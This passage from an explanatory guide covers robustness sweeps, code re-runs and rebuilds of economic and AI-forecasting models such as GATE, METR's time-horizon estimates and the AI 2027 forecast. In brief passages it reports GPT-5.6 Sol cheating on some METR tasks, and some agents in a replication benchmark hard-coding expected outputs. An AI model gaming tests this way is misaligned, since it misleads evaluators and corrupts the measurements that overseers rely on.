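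This method assumes that companies invest until the last dollar just earns back its cost, and it needs no ρ, compute threshold or date for full automation. If rivalry or excitement has made companies overbuild, the result is too high, and nothing in the model would show it. Other simplifications lower the result. The model treats all of the 2022 spending as AI investment, although some of it paid for warehouses and offices, and it assumes that AI doesn't make the rest of the economy more productive. The method is a useful alternative to GATE because they share few assumptions.

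### Making an assumption table

Latham-Proença's technical note includes a table of the five main inputs with a column headed "What supports it?". The entry for the share of tasks that AI will eventually do begins "No useful point estimate". According to its entry, the growth rate of 18% a year after full automation comes from a theoretical paper by Korinek and Suh and is not an independent estimate.

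The note also traces the 18% to Korinek and Suh's formula, which subtracts a discount rate of 4% and depreciation of 10% from machine productivity of 50%, then divides by an η of 2. With GATE's η of 1.45, the same formula gives 25%. The assumptions behind a borrowed number belong in the table as well.

For GATE, a table that also gives the direction of each assumption and an alternative might start like this:

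| Assumption | Why it is there | Evidence | Effect on growth or investment | Rival form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant ρ of −0.65 | Simple formula with bottlenecks | Estimates for capital and labour, not tasks | Probably raises it | ρ of −2.3, or a ρ that changes as AI improves |
| Workers move at once to other tasks | Solver need not plan each move | Studies of past shocks find slow movement | Raises it | Nobody moves |
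| AI does no research | Avoids runaway growth | AI already does some research | Lowers it | Automated research tasks, as in Davidson's model |
| No progress outside AI | Keeps the model solvable | Productivity has grown for decades | Lowers it | Growth of 1.2% a year |
| One planner | No need to model competition | None | Probably raises it | Saving rate set by the user |
| Planner knows AI will do every task | One future to plan for | None | Raises it | A true path that stops at 50% |
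| One order of tasks | One number measures difficulty | Robots lag behind office software | Unclear | Separate groups for office and physical work |

Searching the documentation for phrases such as "for simplicity", "for tractability" and "we abstract from" helps fill in the second column. Many conveniences have no such label because they are standard in the field and the modeller no longer notices them. Writing out every equation and asking why it has that form will find most of these. A reason such as "other papers do this" belongs in the table too.

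Where possible, it is better to work out the direction of an assumption's effect with a small calculation, since intuition is unreliable. When the direction depends on another assumption, it helps to note which one.

A rival form should be one an informed critic would defend, and it must fit the same starting facts as the original. If a modeller changes λ, θ must also change so that software still improves at today's rate in the first year. Otherwise the comparison mixes a new assumption with a different starting point. If the full model can't handle the rival form, the modeller can test it in the ceiling formula or a two-task model.

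The next check is to change assumptions together as well as one at a time. At 50% automation, GATE's ceiling on effective labour is 5.8. Using Jones and Tonetti's σ alone lowers it to 2.7, and only keeping displaced workers idle lowers it to 2.9. Making both changes lowers it to 1.35, so the separate tests would not show how little growth remains.

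## Varying parameters and model structure

In a robustness sweep, modellers re-run a model with many parameter values and several versions of its equations to see which conclusions still hold. They can't try every combination, and a badly chosen set of runs can make a fragile result look robust.

### One parameter at a time, or all together

The simplest sweep changes one parameter at a time from its default and records the headline result. It needs few runs and is easy to explain, but it only explores settings near the defaults.

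Suppose a model predicts a boom if AI speeds up either software research or chip research, and by default AI speeds up both. Switching off either effect alone leaves the boom in place, but switching off both removes it. A modeller who tested the effects only one at a time would wrongly report that neither matters.

The Morris method, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, repeats the one-at-a-time test from many random starting points. The effect of parameter $i$ at a starting point $x$ is

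$$d_i = \frac{f(x + \Delta e_i) - f(x)}{\Delta}$$

where $f$ is the headline, $\Delta$ is the size of the change and $e_i$ means that only parameter $i$ changes. A large average effect marks a parameter that matters, and a large spread marks one whose effect depends on the other settings. If a boom counts as 1 and no boom as 0, the software switch has an effect of 1 when the chip switch is off and 0 when it is on. Its average effect is 0.5 and so is its spread, so it would attract attention.

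Sobol's method, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, varies everything at once and divides up the variance of the headline. The share that parameter $i$ explains alone is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the headline and $X_i$ is the parameter. If all four combinations of the two switches are equally likely, each switch alone explains a third of the variance, and the last third comes from their interaction.

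Sobol's method gives more information than Morris's but takes more computing time. For a model with 20 parameters, Morris's method with 10 starting points takes 210 runs, while Sobol's with a sample of 1,000 takes about 22,000. A modeller can use Morris's method to find the few parameters that matter, then use Sobol's to study those.

Both methods need a range for every parameter, and a range that is too narrow makes an important parameter seem unimportant. Neither method changes the model's equations. To test alternative equations, modellers have to write each one, and a sweep over them still leaves out any that nobody thought of.

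### METR's study of its own estimates

METR's time horizons are an input to the AI 2027 forecast and its successor, so mistakes in them carry over into forecast dates. In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR tested how much they depend on the analysis, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The data came from 228 tasks, and each AI typically attempted each task eight times. METR's method assumes that an AI's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person a time $t$ is

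$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

$h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest AI METR had measured by then, $h$ was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over an hour, which implies a slope of about 0.6. Because two numbers describe the whole curve, results on easy tasks also affect the estimate for hard ones.

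Until 3 March 2026, METR's program had a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. The program maximised

$$10 \times \text{loglik} - \beta^2$$

where loglik measures how well the curve fits the results. The penalty pulled every slope towards zero and so made the curves too flat. A strong AI succeeds at most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes takes longer to fall to 50%. If the 80% horizon is fixed at 1.2 hours, for example, a slope of 0.7 puts the 50% horizon at 8.7 hours and a slope of 0.6 puts it at 12. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak AIs the penalty had tended to push the 50% horizon down.

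Barry then found a problem in the equation. He altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better than its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so the fit heavily penalizes any failure there. The penalty for failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% is ten times the penalty for failing one with a predicted rate of 50%. A few careless errors on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point towards longer tasks.

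Barry tried eleven alternative methods. Some kept the logistic curve but capped success at 99.5% or gave every AI the same slope. Others used curves with thicker tails or smoothed the observed success rates. For Opus 4.6, the horizon estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% one.

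To compare the methods, he left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with one common slope predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each AI added more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed this independently with 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The common slope beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and a flexible curve shared by all the AIs did better still. Testing predictions this way is the most useful part of the exercise because it gives a reason to prefer some runs of the sweep over others.

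Two other choices mattered as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For other AIs the change was usually 5% to 10%. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can matter.

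The other choice was how to handle noise in the task lengths. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. When no person has finished a task, METR uses researchers' guesses, 80% of which he estimated are within a factor of 4. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high. To correct for this, Barry added extra noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He stressed that the correction is very uncertain and could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

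Barry reported the noise-corrected horizons and the size of each correction, which is enough to work out the uncorrected ones. Together they give 16 estimates of the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, in hours:

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise corrected | Private tasks only | Private tasks, noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
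| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

METR's standard estimate of the horizon is the largest of the 16. Applied to it one at a time, the noise correction, the private tasks and the common slope lower the horizon by 36%, 40% and 30%. Making all three changes together leaves 5.6 hours, rather than the 3.2 hours that multiplying the separate effects would give, because the common slope already removes most of the distortion that noise causes. Testing the changes separately would therefore overstate their combined effect here, though it can understate it in other cases.

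Reasonable modelling choices mostly left the estimates inside METR's confidence intervals, which Barry found somewhat reassuring. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so an estimate could change a lot and still stay inside it. The direction of the changes is more informative, because nearly all of them lowered the estimates.

### The edge of the task set

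METR estimates an AI's 50% point from tasks on both sides of it. An AI from 2023 with a horizon of a few minutes failed most of the longer tasks, so the data determined its curve. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, Opus 4.6 should still succeed 37% of the time on a 30-hour task, and METR had no tasks longer than that. The half of its curve below 50% was therefore almost entirely extrapolated from the equation, and different equations extrapolate differently.

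The few tasks near the edge were also the least well measured. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Barry estimated in an online discussion that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times based on people who had completed them.

By May 2026, METR was warning on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. By Metavert's account, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The scoring decision changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, far more than any choice of curve. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust.

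In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public AI systems' capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Levels, trends and shapes

An error in the level of the time horizon has a limited effect on a forecast. If horizons double every four months, halving all of them delays every date by four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. There was no data to test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did,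 the doubling time could be wrong.

The shape of the trend can matter more than a tenfold difference in the estimate of today's AI. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used two definitions of the 80% horizon, one for a task of average difficulty for its length and one for a task picked at random. The random-task horizon is about ten times shorter because tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. Switching to it delayed the date at which an exponential trend reaches 125 years by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. Keeping the first definition but replacing the exponential trend with a quadratic one, which the data can't rule out, moved the date 34 months earlier, to February 2030.

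The AI Futures Model has the same weakness. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, noted in January 2026 that the arrival of the Automated Coder can move anywhere between 2028 and 2050 depending on one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. METR has little data on this parameter. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of doublings was already uneven within the measured range. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They saw no reason to assume that tasks beyond 30 hours would follow a smooth trend.

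### What GATE's sweep held fixed

GATE's results were less extreme with its three cautious options, which cover research spillovers, investor doubt and workers who don't move to other tasks. The first two cut first-year AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% a year around full automation. Potlogea and Ho concluded that their findings "seem quite robust".

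But the true path in GATE always leads to full automation, and the ceiling on effective labour then disappears for any negative ρ. Varying ρ therefore can't be evidence that the boom will happen.

The 12% figure is a real finding, but the run behind it kept ρ at its default of −0.65. By the hand formula for output, with no extra ordinary capital, raising the automated share from 10% to 40% can increase output by up to 95% if workers move freely and up to 50% if they can't move. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 gives 46% with free movement and only 12% without it. A 12% gain over three years is less than 4% a year, so changing both ρ and the movement of workers would probably overturn the result, even after allowing for some growth in ordinary capital.

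For the investment figure, the runs kept more assumptions fixed, namely the one-year time step, the cost exponent for chips, the starting stock of chips and the amount of computing power needed for full automation. Earlier arithmetic suggests that changing the first two alone could change the spending figure severalfold. The investor-doubt option was also run at only one setting, which gave full automation a 50% chance. A planner who thought full automation unlikely would presumably spend much less.

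Potlogea and Ho worried that adding more and more bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give a desired answer. That concern is fair, and it applies equally to choosing which bottlenecks to leave out. Modellers can address both problems by choosing parameter ranges from outside evidence before seeing any results.

### A ceiling that could not matter

The AI 2027 forecast had a second method besides extending time horizons. It began by predicting when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic took 1.5 as the level of the best human. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and assumed it would level off at 2.0. When they tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, the forecast hardly changed.

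titotal pointed out that it could hardly have done otherwise. On an S-shaped curve with ceiling $L$ and growth rate $k$, the time from the midpoint to a score of 1.5 is

$$t = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1.5}{L - 1.5}$$

If the midpoint and growth rate stay the same, changing the ceiling has this effect:

| Ceiling | Time from midpoint to a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.7/k |
| 2.0 | 1.1/k |
| 1.75 | 1.8/k |
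| 1.55 | 3.4/k |
| 1.5 or below | never |

Every ceiling in the sweep was above the target score, so every run reached the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, a run would never have reached it. When titotal fitted the curve without fixing the ceiling in advance, the fit implied that AI had already almost reached its maximum score. titotal didn't believe this result, because you can't tell from early data where an S-curve will level off. The ceiling was therefore a guess, and the test should have included guesses below 1.5.

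The sweep also had no effect on the headline forecast, which would have been the same even with a ceiling of 1.4. titotal found that the simulation never used the fitted curve, because Lifland and Jurkovic had typed in their own ranges for the date. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" those ranges, but they differed a lot from its results. Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while the curve's ran from early 2026 to early 2027.

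### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used a simulation called World3 to follow population, industry, food, resources and pollution to the year 2100. In the standard run, population and industry grew until resources ran short, then collapsed during the 21st century. Growth still ended before 2100 when the model was re-run with more resources, stricter pollution control, higher farm yields and better birth control. Sensitivity tests on World3 were argued over for much of the 1970s.

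Those improvements were mostly one-off, and exponential growth soon uses up a one-off improvement. In the book's example, known chromium reserves would last 420 years at a constant rate of use, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year. Five times the reserves would last 154 years at that growth rate. So larger stocks and single improvements could delay the end of growth but were unlikely to prevent it.

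Researchers at the University of Sussex replied in *Models of Doom* (1973). They added steady annual percentage improvements in technology to the parts of World3 that lacked them, and this postponed the collapse indefinitely. Meadows and colleagues answered that the Sussex group had assumed endless progress without cost or delay. They also said World3 was meant to show how a growing economy tends to overshoot its limits, not to predict dates. Varying World3's existing parameters could not settle the dispute, which was about whether technology improves in jumps or exponentially, and at what cost.

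In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh, two researchers in South Africa, reported that changing three industrial parameters by 10% each was enough to remove the collapse in population. This sounds devastating, but 10% is a larger change than it looks. Industrial capital in World3 grows at roughly

$$g = \frac{s}{v} - \frac{1}{L}$$

where $s$ is the share of industrial output that goes back into industry, $v$ is the capital needed per unit of yearly output (3 in the model) and $L$ is the life of the capital (14 years). If $s$ is about 35%, capital grows by 4.5% a year. Suppose consumption, which takes 43% of output, rises by a tenth at the expense of reinvestment, while $v$ rises by a tenth and $L$ falls by a tenth. Growth then drops to 1.4%. Small changes in the parameters can remove two-thirds of the growth, because growth is the difference between two larger numbers.

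This makes the standard run a poor guide to the future, but it weakens the book's argument less. Meadows and colleagues wanted people to slow growth to avoid collapse, and a model in which slower growth avoids collapse supports their case.

### Designing and reporting a sweep

1. **State the conclusion so that a run can contradict it.** "Growth passes 10% a year before AI can do half of all tasks" is testable. "Growth speeds up" is true of almost any run.

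2. **Find a value that would overturn it before running anything.** Put that value in the range if an informed critic might believe it. If no value could overturn the conclusion, it follows from the equations, and varying the parameters adds no support.

3. **Take the ranges from evidence, and extend them in both directions.** Moving everything by 10% treats a measured quantity and a guess as equally certain. Where two parameters are linked, vary them together. In METR's fits, for example, a flatter slope usually comes with a longer 50% horizon.

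4. **Screen first, then sample jointly.** Use Morris's method or something similar to find the parameters that matter, and spend most of the runs on combinations of those.

5. **Repeat the sweep for each rival equation.** Refit each one to the same starting facts. Where data exist, hold some back and compare predictions, as Barry did.

6. **Count the failures.** If the solver doesn't converge at extreme settings, report how many runs failed and where. Dropping them silently can remove the very runs that would have contradicted the headline.

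7. **Search for the smallest change that reverses the conclusion.** A random sample may miss it, so look for it deliberately, starting with pairs of parameters.

The report can then be short. For METR's 16 estimates of the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, it would look like this:

| Conclusion | Holds in | Single change to the standard method that overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon is above 5 hours | 16 of 16 runs | None of those tried |
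| The horizon is above 8 hours | 4 of 16 | Leaving out the public tasks, or correcting for noise |
| The horizon is above 10 hours | 3 of 16 | Either of those, or using a common slope |

The share of runs is not a probability, because adding ten more curves like the logistic one would change the shares without adding evidence. The common slope also deserves more weight than the others because it predicted best. The last column is often more useful because it doesn't depend on how many similar runs the modeller included.

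Below the table, the modeller should list what stayed fixed in every run. In all 16 of its runs, METR used essentially the same collection of software tasks and treated the time a task takes people as a measure of its difficulty for AI. Barry thought those two choices were bigger sources of uncertainty than anything he had varied.

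## Re-running and rebuilding a model

Every run in a robustness sweep uses the same program, so a mistake in that program affects all of them. To find the mistake, someone has to get the answer again in a different way. There are three ways to do this, and they expose different faults:

| Exercise | Starting material | Faults it can expose | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the authors' code | Code and data | Published numbers that the code doesn't produce, missing files, unrecorded settings | Mistakes in the code, which come out the same every time |
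| Rebuilding the model | The written description only | Mistakes in the code, gaps in the text, disagreements between the two | Bad assumptions, which the rebuilder copies |
| Building a simpler model | The main mechanism and a few inputs | Errors of scale, headlines that depend on small details | Anything that both models assume |

### Running the same code again

Attempts to re-run published code often fail. In *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, Andrew Chang and Phillip Li (2015) tried to reproduce the results of 67 macroeconomics papers from 13 respected journals. Using only the files the authors had supplied, they reproduced the main qualitative result of 22 papers. With the authors' help, they reproduced 29 of 59, after excluding eight papers that needed confidential data or software Chang and Li didn't own. The most common problem was missing files. Where a journal required authors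 to supply data and code, 29 of 35 papers had them, compared with 11 of 26 elsewhere.

Anyone can download and run the code behind the AI 2027 timelines forecast, but they are unlikely to reproduce the published results exactly. The simulation draws its parameters at random, which is why the AI Futures Project got slightly different results when it re-ran the code. titotal also noticed that the code seemed to start each simulation on the day someone ran it. Since the starting time horizon was fixed at 15 minutes, running the code six months later would move the forecast about six months later without any new evidence.

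A successful re-run can also give people too much confidence in a model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, describes its writer's earlier experiment with the AI 2027 code. The writer had set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero because that part looked suspicious, but had missed many of the other problems that titotal later found.

### The spreadsheet behind a debt threshold

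The best-known failed rebuild in economics was of *Growth in a Time of Debt* (Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, 2010), which reported that rich countries' economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of GDP. Politicians cited the paper to argue for cutting government spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reproduce the result for coursework. He could not get the same number from the public data, and Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet.

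Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin (2013) calculated average growth of 2.2% instead. A spreadsheet formula had left out five countries, but this alone lowered the result by only about 0.3 percentage points. The rest of the difference came from leaving out some years of data and from giving each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above the threshold. New Zealand's economy shrank by 7.6% in 1951, its only high-debt year in the calculation. That year counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19 high-debt years and pulled the average down by more than a percentage point.

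Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula mistake but defended their weighting and pointed out that growth was still lower above the threshold. In the corrected figures, growth was 2.2% above the threshold and 3.2% for debt between 60% and 90% of GDP.

Herndon needed the rebuild to learn that something was wrong and the spreadsheet to find out what. If he had only re-run the spreadsheet, he would have got −0.1% again.

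### What the AI 2027 audit found

The AI 2027 simulation has only about 300 lines of code, so one person could read all of it. titotal turned the code back into equations, compared them with the write-up and then ran the model backwards in time. The backwards run exposed the programming mistake that had made the median date nine months too early.

The mistake was in the formula for how much AI speeds up AI research. With Lifland's median values, the speed-up rises from 1.1 at the start of the simulation to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. The code raised it by a constant percentage per unit of progress. Lifland had meant to do that to the speed-up minus one, so that going from a 10% to a 20% boost would be as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The two versions have the same endpoints but differ everywhere else:

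| Progress towards a superhuman coder | Speed-up in the code | Speed-up Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (the past) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| −25% (the past) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The code would have passed a check of the starting and final values, but when run backwards it gave a speed-up of about 0.6 for 2022. A speed-up below 1 would mean that AI slowed research, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made it 3% to 30% faster.

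The AI Futures Project agreed that this was a bug and admitted that the write-up was too imprecise to prove what Lifland had intended. Someone rebuilding the model from the text would have had to guess the formula, and might have guessed the right one without knowing that the code used a different one.

titotal also found two mismatches between the code and what the public saw. One was that the simulation never used the RE-Bench curve, because the forecasters had typed in their own date ranges. titotal at first called this a falsehood, saying the write-up never mentioned those ranges. They were in a table in the RE-Bench section, so titotal withdrew the charge and apologised, but still thought the text implied that the curve fed into the model.

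The AI Futures Project disagreed about the implication. Its text had explained why the forecasters expected slower progress than the curve predicted, and two forecasters' ranges could not have differed if both had come from the same curve. It still added a sentence to make this clear. It also largely accepted that the RE-Bench step had no purpose and dropped it from the next model.

The other mismatch was in a widely shared graph. Its caption gave 15% shrinkage per doubling instead of the forecast's 10%, and the graph did not come from the simulation. Lifland confirmed it was only meant to give a rough idea of the model. The AI Futures Project later said the higher rate could be seen as a crude allowance for AI speeding up research.

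Months after the critique, the project found that the graph didn't match its caption either. The code made each doubling of the horizon's *logarithm* 15% easier than the last. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so a horizon of 4 minutes would go to 16 and then 256, instead of 8 and then 16. titotal had noticed that the gaps between doublings on the graph did not shrink by a constant 15%, but did not know why.

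The graph mattered because Kokotajlo and Alexander had cited new AI results close to its curve as early evidence for the forecast. The AI Futures Project replied that the real model predicted shorter horizons for 2025, so the new results would have looked even better compared with it. That is probably true of the speed of progress, but the project accepted that the results were weak evidence about the curve's shape. It apologised for the bug and published a new version of the graph with trajectories from the simulation.

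Rebuilds can contain mistakes too. When the AI Futures Project repeated the backwards run with the original code, the exponential version fitted past data much better than it had in titotal's critique, and the project suspected a fault in titotal's rebuild. When an original and a rebuild disagree, the quickest way to find out which is wrong is to test both on a small case that both sides can solve by hand.

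### Checking GATE's documentation by hand

Some rebuilding needs only a calculator. GATE's example of adjustment costs gives a loss of around 70%, but the formula gives 27%. The example appears three times in Epoch AI's online documentation and twice in the *GATE* paper. The 27% depends on how one reads the example, which describes investing "at a rate of 100%" of the existing stock per year.

With a timescale of one year, the quadratic formula is

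$$I_K = I_k + \frac{I_k^2}{2K}$$

where $K$ is the existing stock, $I_k$ is the amount of new capital and $I_K$ is the total cost. The 27% assumes that total spending equals the stock. If the new capital equals the stock instead, $I_K$ is 1.5 times $K$ and the loss is a third.

Neither is close to 70%. On the second reading, a 70% loss would need a timescale of 4.7 years, but GATE allows at most two years for ordinary capital. The writer may have confused the share kept with the share lost, or may have used an exponent of 4, GATE's default for chips, which gives a 73% loss on the second reading.

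The simulation may still use the right formula, because the example is only an illustration. But the example is also the most natural test for someone rebuilding the model, and a correct rebuild would not reproduce its result. Another example is correct. With ρ at −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of tasks should multiply output by $(2/3)^{-2} = 2.25$, which matches the figure given.

The same kind of arithmetic turns up other problems, some of which could change GATE's results:

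- **Where automation starts.** In words, Epoch AI describes the FLOP gap as running from the point where extra compute begins to automate more tasks. The formula beside that description starts at 20% automation, which is also where Davidson's takeoff model starts its gap. GATE begins with 10% of tasks automated, so the two definitions put the threshold in different places. In the first, the largest training run has to grow about 230-fold to reach it. In the second, it has to grow about 40-fold.

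- **Growth rates.** Hardware efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which the documentation converts to 27.5% a year. That is the rate for continuous growth, and the increase from one year to the next would be 32%. Software efficiency doubles every 16 months, which becomes 70% a year. That is the year-to-year increase, and the continuous rate would be 52%. Whichever convention the code uses, one of the two technologies starts at the wrong speed. If growth is continuous, software doubles in 12 months instead of 16.

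- **Research spillovers.** In its appendix, *GATE* describes the spillover option as a planner who underestimates the returns to research by a chosen factor, such as 5. The website instead divides research spending by 5 before calculating its effect. Because growth depends on spending to the power 0.14, this lowers the return on an extra dollar by only 20%. And the formula printed on the website leaves out a factor of 1/5, so taken literally it makes that return four times *higher*.

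- **Starting research budget.** In the *GATE* paper, initial spending on software research is $5 billion a year in one place and $10 billion in another. Here the arithmetic settles the matter. The paper also gives a constant of 0.0307, which it calculated from this spending, and only $5 billion gives that value.

The disagreement over spillovers affects how to interpret Potlogea and Ho's finding that this option hardly changed first-year AI investment. The finding is surprising if the planner takes into account a fifth of the true return on research, but not if it takes into account four-fifths.

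### Independent and simpler versions

Cai, Judd and Lontzek exposed the effect of DICE's ten-year time steps by rebuilding the model in continuous time. Re-running Nordhaus's own code would not have revealed it. David Anthoff and others have rewritten several versions of DICE in the programming language Julia, with tests that compare the results with Nordhaus's.

A much simpler model can check the size of the answer. *Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium* (Golosov, Hassler, Krusell and Tsyvinski, 2014) uses assumptions that reduce the best carbon tax to a formula. As a share of world output, the tax depends only on how much people discount the future, how much damage carbon does, and how long it stays in the air. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the tax was $57 per ton of carbon, compared with about $30 in earlier work by Nordhaus and Boyer. Because the formula has only three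 inputs, it is easy to ask which one accounts for the gap, which need not come from a mistake in either model.

Energy modellers have tried to make such comparisons routine. DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2012) argued in *The case for repeatable analysis with energy economy optimization models* that modellers should publish their code and data, and share small test systems for checking models against each other. One such system is Utopia, an imaginary country that came with the older energy model MARKAL. The developers of the open models OSeMOSYS and Temoa used it to compare their results with MARKAL's.

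METR's simpler model of AI timelines can serve as a check on the AI Futures Model, as the carbon tax formula does for DICE. The two models gave similar dates, so the larger model's many extra details probably matter little to its date. But a simple model can agree by luck, or because its author had the larger model's answer in mind. titotal drew six simple curves, each with a reason for trusting particular data points. Five reached Lifland's goal of a 10-year time horizon, in mid-2026, the end of 2026, mid-2029, mid-2031 and 2035, and the sixth never did. titotal endorsed none of them. A simple model is a more useful check if its author chooses its form and inputs before seeing the larger model's result.

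### AI systems that replicate papers

Few people have time to rebuild someone else's model, but AI agents may soon do much of this work. Two benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 test re-running and rebuilding separately. CORE-Bench gives an AI a paper's code and data and asks it to run them and answer questions about the results. Its makers declared it solved in December 2025, after they corrected mistakes in their own grading and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 95%. PaperBench gives the AI only the paper, and the best score at its launch in April 2025 was 21%. Part of the gap between the two scores reflects progress in AI, since they come from different models tested eight months apart.

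*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) also covers rebuilding. It turns 100 papers on machine learning and AI for science into 310 tasks, each with one results figure removed. An agent gets the rest of the paper, an hour and a seventh of a graphics chip, and has to run the experiment, usually on a smaller scale, and draw the missing figure. Another AI marks the attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria, including whether the agent carried out the experiment and whether it cheated.

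Falck and colleagues' agent, Faraday, is a small model that directs GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of the science tasks, which it had not trained on. These percentages compare agents and don't measure the share of papers that any agent replicated successfully. They also found that Faraday was more likely to carry out the method behind a result, while other agents sometimes wrote the expected output directly into the code.

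A forecasting model with 300 lines of code should be much easier to rebuild than a machine-learning experiment. Modellers could give an AI agent their write-up without the code or the results, and ask it to build the model and list everything it had to guess. For AI 2027, that list would probably have included the formula for the research speed-up. Hiding the results is important because an agent or a person who knows the expected answer can adjust the guesses until the model produces it.

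### Publishing a model that others can rebuild

1. **Write out every equation the code uses.** Include units, and state whether each growth rate is continuous or year-to-year.

2. **Keep the default values in one file.** The code should read them from that file, and so should the tables in the paper and on the website. Two copies of a number will eventually disagree.

3. **Give the code a version number and attach it to every result.** This includes graphs made for social media. If a graph is only a sketch, the caption should state that.

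4. **Record the random seed, the number of runs and the start date.** The seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws, so anyone who uses the same seed and software gets the same output. The start date should be a fixed input and never today's date.

5. **Record the solver settings.** Give the starting guess, the tolerance and the step limit, and state which of the last two ended the run. Dubé and colleagues' work on loose tolerances shows how much these can matter.

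6. **Mark every place where judgement replaced a calculation.** If the forecasters looked at a fitted curve and then typed in their own range, publish the curve, the range and the reason for the difference.

7. **Include test cases with their expected output.** At least one should be small enough to work out by hand. With GATE's default settings, spending ten times the value of the chip stock in one year should add exactly 100% to it. With AI 2027's median settings and no speed-up from AI research, a time horizon of 15 minutes should take 29.3 months to reach 250 hours. Another test should cover the whole model, with the main variables for every year to four or more digits. A rebuild can then be compared with the original year by year, and the first year in which they differ usually points to the equation responsible.

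8. **Pay people to find mistakes, and publish the corrections.** The AI Futures Project paid two bounties of $500 for criticisms that moved one median forecast by more than two years, which makes this some of the cheapest checking that any AI forecast has had.

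## Testing a model against data it was not fitted to

An out-of-sample check compares a model's output with data that nobody used to build or fit the model, which tests whether the world behaves as the model predicts. A close fit to the original data is much weaker evidence, because the modeller chose the equations and parameters to produce it. An independent rebuild can show that the program does what its author intended, but it doesn't test the model against the world.

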